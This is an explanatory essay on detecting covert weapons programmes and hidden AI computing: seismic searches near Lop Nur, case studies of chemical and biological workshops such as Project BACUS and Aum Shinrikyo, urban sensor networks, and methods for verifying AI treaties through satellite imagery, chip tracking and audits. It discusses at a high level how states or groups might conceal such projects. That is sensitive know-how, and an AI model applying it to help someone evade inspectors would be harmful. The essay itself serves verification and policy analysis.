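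More sensitive seismic methods detect smaller events, but they also produce more candidates that must be distinguished from nuclear tests. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the CTBTO's recordings for signals that resembled past events, which he says can lower the detection limit about tenfold. He covered three days and an area roughly 750 kilometres across that included Lop Nur. The organisation's standard catalogue listed one event there, while his search produced 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June. Two thirds fell within the same nine hours of the day, and he thinks most came from open-pit mines and other industry.

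With a lower detection limit, analysts have more explosions to explain, almost all of them legal. They still have to check Kitov's candidate events themselves. Kitov notes that a muffled explosion in hard rock could be detected if radioactive gas seeped up through cracks.

The public evidence fits a small nuclear test, a mining blast or an earthquake. American agencies may have better evidence they have not released. In any case, a very small test would be less useful to a country trying to build its first bomb than to a country like China, which can use one to check the safety of its weapons or refine a design.

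The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that on 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts. The test-ban treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but these cannot begin until nine more countries, including China and the United States, ratify it.

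The US government has looked for a way around this. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October Washington was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. A visit to Lop Nur would come too late to find the short-lived gases from any test in 2020. Inspectors could probably settle the accusation only by drilling into the right tunnel, where debris from a nuclear explosion would stay radioactive for decades.

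## Whether small chemical and biological workshops can be told from ordinary ones

Chemical and biological weapons workshops are usually hard to tell from ordinary ones because they can use much the same tanks, pipes and ingredients as pesticide factories, breweries and vaccine laboratories. Such equipment is called *dual-use* because it has both ordinary and weapons uses. Even an inspector inside may be unable to tell what the workshop is for. A secret centrifuge plant is easier to identify because it contains uranium, which few others nearby have a reason to handle.

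### Chemicals run out, microbes multiply

Because a chemical reaction cannot yield more material than goes into it, anyone who wants a large amount of a chemical weapon has to buy, move and store a large amount of *precursors*, the ingredients used to make it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, had acquired more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients, according to *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996). Governments control the most distinctive precursors, but many others are common industrial chemicals, and a large delivery of those looks odd only if the customer has no business that could use them.

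Many of the ingredients for chemical weapons corrode metal, so a plant that uses them needs resistant equipment and frequent repairs. Leaks can smell, kill plants or leave compounds in the soil that a laboratory can identify long afterwards. Some of these compounds have few innocent explanations, although a single soil sample can mislead, as the dispute over the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan showed.

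Thirty doublings turn one microbial cell into about a billion, so a record of the original sample would give investigators almost no idea how much its owner has since produced. Microbes need a nutrient-rich growth medium to multiply, and Iraq's unusually large imports of it helped expose its biological programme in the 1990s. But Iraq was working on the scale of a state, and ordinary laboratories buy growth medium all the time.

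The outside signs of a fermenter are a little heat and steam and perhaps a smell, as with a brewery. Vaccine production resembles weapons work even more closely, because some vaccine makers grow the dangerous microbe itself.

| | Chemical workshop | Biological workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Precursors in bulk | A small sample that multiplies |
| Ordinary equivalent | Pesticide or drug factory | Brewery, biopesticide or vaccine plant |
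| Traces near the building | Odour, corrosion, dead plants, residues in soil | Some heat and steam, sometimes an odour |
| Best physical evidence | The agent or one of its breakdown products | The organism itself |
| Main difficulty | Legal factories use similar chemicals | Legal laboratories may hold the same organism |

### A germ plant in the Nevada desert

Between 1998 and 2000 the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, set up a small germ plant and tried to detect it from outside. It called the experiment Project BACUS (spelled BACHUS in some accounts), short for Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures.

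The agency put the laboratory in an old recreation hall and barber shop at the Nevada Test Site. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* describes it as a room about 20 feet by 10, reached by walking past pool tables and a dusty bar. Lowy (2001) reported in *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* that the team bought its equipment from hardware stores, catalogues and commercial suppliers. The team was made up of microbiologists and engineers with experience common in the drug or pesticide industry, and included no germ-warfare experts. The project cost about $1.6 million.

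Within weeks the team was growing two harmless bacteria that form spores, as anthrax does. One is a common pesticide ingredient. The team ran the plant in the winter of 1999 and again in the summer of 2000 to test for differences between the seasons.

The agency placed sensors around the building and farther away to pick up heat, sounds, odours and particular chemicals. The project also considered purchases that could reveal a workshop, as police do when they look for methamphetamine laboratories. According to GlobalSecurity.org's *Nevada Test Site*, the agency intended the building as a target for sensors on the ground, in aircraft and in space.

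The agency kept the sensor results secret. In October 2001, its spokeswoman, Major Linda Ritchie, refused to tell AlterNet's reporter whether the team had found any signatures or to describe them. GlobalSecurity.org concluded that the public did not know whether the sensors had detected the plant.

Other accounts are more definite. Lowy reported that the plant had no significant signature for police or intelligence agencies to look for. She quoted Craig Smith, an infectious-disease specialist and former army instructor, as her source for this, but it is unclear whether he worked on the project. She also interviewed Jay Davis, who had headed the agency and overseen BACUS, but his quoted remarks are about what the plant could produce and how hard the product would be to spread.

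Ten years later, the *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011) from the WMD Center, a research group led by two former senators, went further. It said without qualification that the plant had produced no observable signature, and concluded that American intelligence would find a hidden plant extremely hard or impossible to detect. It relied on a book by the journalists who had revealed the project, not on the sensor data. It also said the team had made "weaponized" spores, but Davis, who was in a better position to know, told Lowy that the team had stopped short of this to avoid violating the treaty against biological weapons.

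The public evidence therefore suggests that the signature was weak, but does not prove there was none. Nobody has published how close the sensors were, how often they gave false alarms or how faint a trace they could detect. Without those figures, "no significant signature" could mean that the plant was nearly invisible or merely that it was hard to detect with 1999 instruments.

The desert has little industry to add heat and vapour to the background, so sensors that failed there would probably do worse in a town. But the plant also had no neighbours to complain about a smell or wonder why a disused barber shop was getting deliveries. Nor did the team try to spread its product, which real attackers would have to do and which might expose them.

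Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed the project in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (The New York Times, 4 September 2001). The Pentagon had not told the White House about the project. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows research for protective purposes, and a senior official maintained that the American projects complied. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Bush administration had recently rejected a draft agreement that would have required states to declare some defensive research sites and let inspectors visit.

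If foreign inspectors had found the plant anyway, the fermenter, pipes and bacteria would have looked the same whether the Americans were studying a weapon or practicing to make one. The inspectors would have needed documents or staff testimony to tell the difference.

### What Aum Shinrikyo's neighbours smelled

Aum Shinrikyo worked on both chemical and biological weapons, and in both cases people living nearby noticed something wrong.

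*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) describes how residents of Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, began to complain in late June 1993 of a foul smell from the cult's eight-storey headquarters. The local environmental office heard from five residents on 29 June, then received 41 complaints the next day and 118 on 1 July, when a mist drifted from the roof. Officials asked to look inside, but the cult refused. The officials took air samples, photographed the roof and collected some of the dark fluid that had run down the wall. Apart from the smell, they found no obvious danger to health. By the time they inspected the building on 16 July, the equipment had gone.

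Members of the cult later testified that they had been spraying anthrax bacteria. Officials had kept the fluid in a refrigerator, but nobody tested it for microbes until after November 1999, more than six years later. The laboratory found anthrax bacteria of a strain that Japanese veterinarians used as a vaccine. A survey of local doctors found no human cases.

Officials had collected decisive physical evidence within days, but none of them suspected a biological weapon, so they did not order the test that would have identified it. They could not identify it from the smell either, and nobody has established what caused the smell. The smell was also a very late warning, because the cult was already spraying.

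The cult's chemical work left clearer traces. Japan's Ministry of Justice dates the cult's sarin plant from about November 1993 to late December 1994. The plant was in a building named Satyam No. 7 in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where three judges were about to rule on a lawsuit against the cult. The gas killed seven people. Suspicion first fell on a former chemical salesman who kept chemicals at home, though none of those chemicals could have caused the deaths.

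Two weeks later, a strong odour spread across the dairy farms near the cult's compound and reportedly killed vegetation. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, recounts that the cult refused to let police in and that the police did not pursue the matter.

The complaint took months to reach people who could interpret it. Takashi Kakimi, who then headed the criminal affairs bureau of Japan's National Police Agency, gives the dates on the police side in *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan describes the newspaper report that followed.

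| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July 1994 | Residents notice the odour near the compound |
| Late September | A regional police force tells the national agency about the fumes and dead plants |
| 7 October | The agency orders soil samples |
| 16 November | Its laboratory confirms sarin residue |
| 1 January 1995 | The Yomiuri newspaper reports the residue on its front page |
| 20 March | The cult attacks the Tokyo subway |
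| 22 March | Planned date of the police search |

The National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024) dates the leak to about four months after the Matsumoto attack, closer to the soil sampling than to the first complaint. The compound in the soil was methylphosphonic acid, which forms when sarin breaks down. Other forensic work showed that the cult had bought large amounts of sarin precursors, but the purchases attracted no attention before Matsumoto.

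Police therefore had laboratory evidence of sarin 124 days before the subway attack, which killed fourteen people and injured thousands. The National Academies say it is unknown why police waited, but suggest several influences. Japanese law protected registered religious groups from investigation into their activities or doctrine, and no Japanese law banned making chemical weapons. The cult also had a reputation for fighting and suing anyone who challenged it. According to Kakimi, rules on jurisdiction also constrained the police.

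Kakimi has since expressed regret, saying in The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* that police could have searched the sites before completing their other investigations, because they already suspected sarin was there. He told The Japan Times (2025), "We didn't expect an attack."

A more sensitive detector would not have solved this problem, because police had a chemical trace, a location and a suspect group. Families had been reporting kidnappings and assaults by the cult since 1989. Close surveillance of its leaders might have revealed the subway plan, so the case offers some support for watching people. But police already had good reason to watch them, and could have done so without monitoring everyone else in Japan.

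Acting on a warning can itself be dangerous. The Senate staff learned that Japanese authorities had come to see the subway attack as a diversion, meant to disrupt a police search that the cult knew was coming. The police planned to look for a man the cult had kidnapped.

### What satellites could not show about the Soviet programme

Even an enormous biological weapons programme can be hard to identify. In 1974, two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network of institutes and factories. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and several of its plants could serve both civilian and military purposes.

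Satellites could easily photograph buildings on that scale. American analysts saw guarded complexes with features such as tall chimneys and refrigerated storage, and suspected germ weapons work at several. But vaccine plants also burn waste and refrigerate cultures, and the photographs could not show what was growing inside.

A stronger clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Outside researchers could not investigate until the 1990s, when they mapped where the victims had been at the time of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site, which is hard to reconcile with tainted meat.

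Defectors explained what the buildings were for. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. According to Miller and colleagues, American intelligence had suspected both the Soviet Union and Iraq of secretly producing germ weapons, but learned the full extent of the programs only after officials from both countries defected.

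American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made them suspicious, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive, and the inspections alone did not settle the matter. The visitors knew what to look for partly because Pasechnik had told them.

A small biological project is harder to detect because it leaves less for a satellite to photograph and involves fewer people who might talk.

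### A garden hose and a house cleaner

In late 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running from a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with many hazardous-material markings. *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), slides from the Southern Nevada Counter Terrorism Center (SNCTC), records that officials served a warrant in March 2023 and that material they suspected of containing viruses, other microbes and parasites was then destroyed. The clean-up cost local government about $350,000.

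The business behind the laboratory sold Covid and pregnancy test kits. Federal health officials visited but did not test the samples, so nobody can say with confidence what all the containers held. A congressional committee later criticised the officials for not testing them.

Some of the laboratory's contents had gone to Las Vegas, where someone had tried to open another laboratory. The slides trace items to a private house in late 2023. *Behind Las Vegas Suspected Biolab, Same Chinese National as California Lab* (Zhou, 2026) reports that police and federal agents searched two houses in Las Vegas on 31 January and 1 February 2026, after a tip from a house cleaner. Both houses had been short-term rentals.

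Officers sent in a robot first and took several air samples, and TribLive reports that they saw no threat to the public. The FBI collected 1,266 samples. By the time the counter-terrorism centre prepared its slides, a laboratory had tested 15 of those samples and found influenza A and B.

The owner of the house, Jia Bei Zhu, had been in custody since 2023, and his lawyer denied that he was involved in a laboratory there. On 6 May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of 12 counts of fraud over the Reedley business (Mid Valley Times, *Reedley biolab operator found guilty on 12 counts of fraud*, 2026). No public evidence shows that anyone at either place was making a weapon.

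An official enforcing building rules noticed the warehouse in Reedley, and a cleaner noticed the material in Las Vegas, which had apparently sat on a residential street for about two years. No sensor had detected the warehouse or the material. Both people were at or near the premises for reasons unrelated to weapons.

The counter-terrorism centre also lists among its lessons the lack of clear authority to regulate or investigate such laboratories. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) calls for better oversight of biological research. A register of private laboratories would make detection easier because inspectors could act on an unregistered laboratory without first proving what it was for, just as nuclear inspectors can object to an undeclared enrichment plant without proving that its owners want a bomb. A register would not help if the staff of a registered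 laboratory misused it.

### Chemical sensors in police cars

If neighbours can smell a chemical workshop, instruments might detect it more reliably. The US military research agency DARPA spent five years developing a network of sensors to detect chemical, biological, radioactive and explosive threats across a city. This programme, SIGMA+, extended an earlier one, SIGMA, which had built a network for radiation alone.

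DARPA's researchers first took background measurements of the air during the 2018 Indianapolis 500, a motor race. That autumn, they released harmless chemicals in the empty speedway to test whether the sensors could identify them and locate their source (DARPA, 2019). DARPA judged that the sensors performed extremely well, but an empty speedway is an easier setting than a city, where restaurants, petrol stations and dry cleaners also release vapours.

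DARPA's *Indianapolis Testing Advances Capabilities of Chemical, Biological Threat Detection Sensors* (2020) reports that researchers collected more than 250 hours of air data from five of the city's neighbourhoods in one week in August 2020. If they divided the time equally, that is about 50 hours per neighbourhood. This is enough to train software on many daily smells, but not on the smells of winter heating or a factory's occasional cleaning.

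In a three-month trial that followed in 2021, the researchers put sensors in several Indianapolis police vehicles. According to DARPA's *WMD Threat Sensors Integrated, Tested in Police Vehicles* (2021), the team mapped the chemicals and microbes normally present in the city's air and released ethanol and other benign chemicals to imitate the production of home-made explosives, drugs or other hazards. A laboratory-grade instrument on a mobile platform measured what was actually in the air, as a check on the sensors. DARPA reports that the team cut nuisance alarms by 75 per cent.

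That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many false alarms there were originally. If the vehicles had produced 20 a day, five would remain, and police could probably check them all, but if they had produced 4,000, a thousand would remain. The announcement also omits the share of test releases that the sensors detected. Setting the sensors to ignore weaker readings cuts false alarms but misses more real sources, while software that has learned to recognise a bakery can cut false alarms without missing more real sources. Only a detection rate would show which method produced the reduction.

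Coverage is another limit. If a sensor vehicle passes a building once a day and vapour escapes for an hour, the vehicle has about a 1 in 24 chance of being there to detect it, even if the wind blows towards the road. DARPA's goal was to equip a whole city fleet, so that vehicles would pass each place more often.

The programme ended with three weeks of exercises in the summer of 2023. DARPA (2023) reports that the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs airports, bridges and tunnels, drove a small fleet of sensor vehicles through simulated attacks and prepared to use the system regularly. DARPA again gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The exercises familiarised officers with the equipment but did not test whether it would find a real workshop without a tip-off.

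Biological detection is harder, because city air always contains bacteria, pollen and mould. Some instruments illuminate airborne particles and measure how they glow. The National Academies point to laboratory work showing that other effects can obscure the differences between species, so the glow may show that something biological is present without identifying it. These instruments also detect only airborne microbes, and a cloud of microbes in a street is more likely to come from an attack under way than from preparation for one. A biological sensor in a police car therefore mainly warns of attacks.

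SIGMA+ also strayed from Christine Peterson's principle that such sensors should ignore illegal drugs. DARPA held workshops with the Indianapolis police on using the technology for other work, including detecting drug manufacturing. There is a practical case for this, since drug laboratories are far more common than weapons workshops and would give police regular practice with real sources. But DARPA and the police were discussing the expansion Peterson feared before the system entered service.

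### Following waste through the sewers

European researchers have tried similar sensors above ground and in sewers. In LOTUS, an EU-funded project that began in 2009, researchers designed detectors for police cars and other service vehicles. The detectors would record suspicious vapours during normal driving and report the substance, time and place to a central database, where analysts could look for repeated readings from one area. A later project, EMPHASIS, combined sensors in sewers with others above ground, so that an alert could narrow the search before investigators brought more precise instruments to the street. Another, SYSTEM, applied the idea to both home-made explosives and synthetic drugs.

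A staged test of a prototype can show that the sensor recognises the right chemical, but it gives much less information about how often the sensor would react to legal products in an ordinary city. Several chemicals useful for home-made explosives also occur in cleaning products and cosmetics, so a single reading is weak evidence, and an unusual combination of chemicals that keeps recurring in one branch of a sewer is much stronger evidence.

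Sewage has revealed waste from drug production. In the early 2010s, Dutch scientists measured an unusually high load of the drug MDMA in Utrecht's sewage. The human body processes the two mirror-image forms of the molecule at different rates, so the balance between them changes after someone takes the drug. The balance in Utrecht indicated that most of the MDMA had never passed through a person. The scientists thought that someone had probably dumped it, perhaps in connection with a police raid on a nearby production site. Chemical analysis could therefore distinguish unconsumed MDMA from the MDMA that users excrete.

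No such test exists for every substance, and microbes are especially difficult because sewage is full of them. A pathogen in the sewer usually comes from infected people, which helps health agencies track outbreaks but makes sewage a poor way to identify a laboratory.

Waste in a sewer is easier to trace to its source than waste in the air, because it travels through fixed pipes. If each junction joined two equal branches, investigators could trace a steady discharge to one of 1,024 buildings in ten steps by finding the contaminated branch at each junction (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The waste would also be more concentrated closer to the source, about a hundred times more so in a local pipe serving 1,000 people than at a treatment works serving 100,000.

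The search works best for a drug laboratory that produces waste week after week. A small weapons project might discharge very little, or only once, and the water could carry the trace past the next junction before anyone checked there.

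## Whether a large AI project can be hidden

Training one of the most capable AI models takes halls full of computers and as much electricity as a city uses, so it leaves much larger physical traces than a biological weapons workshop. Some researchers want governments to restrict such projects by international agreement. An agreement might cap the size of training runs or require safety tests before a company releases a powerful model widely. Enforcing either rule would require finding large projects that a government had not declared and telling forbidden runs from the many legal ones.

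### Why training needs so much power

To train a model, engineers feed it text or other data and repeatedly adjust its billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. A run that keeps 100,000 chips busy for three months would take a single chip 25,000 years. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and the fastest links work only over short distances. Copper cables reach about 3 metres and common optical ones about 50, so builders pack the chips tightly. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which the site has to remove.

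Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts alone and about 150 megawatts with their servers and network switches. The larger figure is slightly above Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 130 megawatts. Both totals are more than a hundred thousand American homes use.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons to build an agreement around computing power. Advanced AI requires it, and the hardware can be withheld and is bulky enough to monitor, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The computing used to train leading models has also roughly doubled every six months for a decade. If the growth reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continues, the largest site in 2030 will hold two million chips and need 9 gigawatts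 of power.

### Counting fans from above

Epoch AI publishes a catalogue of large AI data centres, compiled mostly from public sources. Its *Methodology* explains how analysts get from a rumour to an estimate of computing power.

They start with a lead, usually from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the site as Amazon's because its buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

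Next they check that the building is a data centre by looking for cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse can be just as big, but usually has only lorries and loading bays around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An image in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres shows most of these features, but the small fans on some chillers are visible only in a sharper one.

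The analysts then count and measure the cooling units. Epoch AI has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so it can use the number and size of a unit's fans to estimate how much heat the unit removes. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts.

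Three formulas lead from cooling to chips. "IT power" is the power that the computing equipment uses, and each overhead allows for other equipment:

- IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead
- total power = IT power × 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for most others
- number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

A site with 150 megawatts of IT power would hold about 123,000 chips that use 700 watts each. This assumes an overhead factor of 1.74, which Epoch AI uses when it lacks better data.

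Analysts can't see the chips from above, so they infer the type from the owner's purchases and the date the site opened. This guess matters a great deal because a site's computing power depends on its chips as well as its electricity. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is the largest by electrical power in Epoch AI's catalogue, at 1,037 megawatts. It has about a quarter less computing power than Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which draws 946 megawatts.

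Product specifications suggest that a cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. This comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the group had adjusted the model using the same data. Epoch AI's broader analysis found that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For a site estimated at 150 megawatts, that range is 107 to 210 megawatts.

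Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Having several independent sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

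### The half without an address

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent, which left about 54 per cent that it could not locate. The catalogue opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By December 2026 it listed 96 sites, and its coverage had roughly tripled.

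Most of the missing half is probably not hidden. Epoch AI has focused on the United States, and many sites below 100 megawatts get little publicity. Some of Amazon's standard buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

A secret project would be harder to find than these figures suggest, because its owners would not announce it or file honest permits. Epoch AI relies heavily on announcements and permits to find sites and check its estimates. Governments have better satellites, informants and intercepted messages, but nobody has published a test of how well they can find a large computing site that its owner is trying to hide.

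The Federation of American Scientists reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in 2024 that satellite images could reveal much about the number of chips, their type or their power use. Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power but largely right about chip type. Images also don't show who is using the machines, since AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms, and they can't distinguish a legal training run from a forbidden one.

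### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory. They would count existing chips where they are installed, then use cameras and repeat visits to check that none had been removed.

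Servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it a message and timing its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the message being sent must come from less than 150 kilometres away. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how many chips go missing when export law is the only safeguard. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the time, and roughly a third of China's.

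Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up smuggling cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a central estimate of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave a central estimate of 700,000.

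Stocktaking uncovered one of the largest cases of possible chip diversion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material in a similar way, by comparing what a plant has received with what it still holds. A discrepancy does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

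The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI assumes is about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to smuggled electronics. The real total is ten times the known one if only 10 per cent of smuggling becomes public, but only a quarter larger if 80 per cent does.

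Even the low end of the range is nearly three times the 100,000 chips in the example above. But these chips did not go to one project. In 2024, reporters found at least 70 dealers, many of whom sold a few dozen chips a month. Reselling the chips is also legal inside China, so nobody there had to account for them. Inspectors could demand to see the chips if China signed an agreement that allowed it.

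Estimates of China's total computing power also depend on what analysts count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's supply, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It includes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese customers rent through the cloud. Some rented chips are abroad, in Malaysia for example, where an inspector in China would not see them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes just over 5 per cent of the world's supply to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, but it counts only the chips they own.

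### What a deal between Washington and Beijing might find

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan in July 2026 for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the governments could trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers and manufacturers. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect.

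This is far more than the 46 per cent that Epoch AI could place, but governments would have sales records and legal powers that a research group lacks. The AI Futures Project also estimated that if the Chinese government started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

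These estimates look optimistic compared with Epoch AI's central figure for smuggling, about 3 per cent of the world total. The two numbers measure different things, since many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres where an inspector could count them. But smugglers falsify the customer records that much of the tracing depends on, so reaching 98.5 per cent would require real access to sites inside China and accurate records outside it.

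Even a small missing share can be a lot of chips. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 per cent is 300,000, enough for three training runs of 100,000 chips each. According to the plan, such a project would still fall far behind the legal ones. Its forecasters calculated that the owner of the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That forecast depends on how quickly AI improves with limited computing power, which is much harder to estimate than the number of missing chips.

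### A data centre under the sea

Putting a data centre on the seabed would hide its building and cooling equipment from satellites. In September 2026, Teague and colleagues published a study of whether a secret seabed data centre could train a frontier model, and whether anyone would notice.

Existing underwater data centres are small. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial pods off Hainan. A 100,000-chip project would need 150 to 200 megawatts. That would take roughly 75 to 100 pods even if each could use 2 megawatts, and no fully submerged pod is known to have used that much.

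| Method | During construction | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Nothing to detect | Useful only in very shallow or calm water |
| Sound | Not the main opportunity | Perhaps 5–20 km, but the source is hard to identify |
| Satellite photographs and radar | The best opportunity | Cannot see the pods, but may see repair ships |

In calm, fresh water, 150 megawatts of heat might warm the surface by about 0.7 °C. The sea's temperature often varies naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 °C, and coastal currents would usually dilute the heat until the warming was smaller than that. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant generates far more heat and releases it at the surface.

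The site's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the mains supply. A floating microphone might detect this hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so an inspector would need other evidence, such as a sonar image of the seabed. Most of the microphone's useful range is also within a country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from shore, so inspectors would probably need permission, and a refusal would arouse suspicion.

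Satellites are much more likely to detect such a site while it is being built. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the heavy power cables it needs, and commercial ships of this kind broadcast their positions. The study assumes that a similar number of shipyards could build the pressure vessels. Analysts could watch both the ships and the shipyards for unusual work, but they would miss any cable laid before monitoring began.

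Repairs could provide later chances to detect a hidden project. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Many common faults require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand. A government could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would be expensive and take a lot of time.

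Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites a less likely threat than underground ones or data centres that look like ordinary industrial buildings. Construction on land attracts less attention, though the finished site may be easier to detect. So inspectors mainly need a way to identify a data centre among thousands of factories and warehouses. The distinctive cooling equipment that Epoch AI looks for may be less obvious in a building designed for concealment.

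### Sensors, audits and staff

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle show on its own whether a country was following the rules. The layers cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
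|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip has run | Needs hardware that rival states can trust |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for the site's activity | Needs a separate trusted computer to check samples |
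| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The hardware layers would show what a known data centre has been computing, which satellites cannot. Inspectors could check this by accounting for the site's chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The owner would declare how it had used them, and inspectors would rerun samples of the work on a computer that both sides trusted. If inspectors could confirm 95 per cent of the hours, 3.6 million would remain unexplained each month. A run of 100,000 chips over 90 days needs 216 million chip-hours, which would take the site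 five years to accumulate at that rate.

The same audit would be much less useful for detecting small runs. If the agreement banned runs a hundred times smaller, one month's unexplained hours would be more than enough to complete a banned run. Inspectors would then have to account for nearly every hour.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler restriction that limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could still generate text answers to users' questions, but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors would need access to the building, but would not have to see the company's code.

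Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would also have to confirm that no one had assembled a large, decentralised collection of chips that could be used to break the rules.

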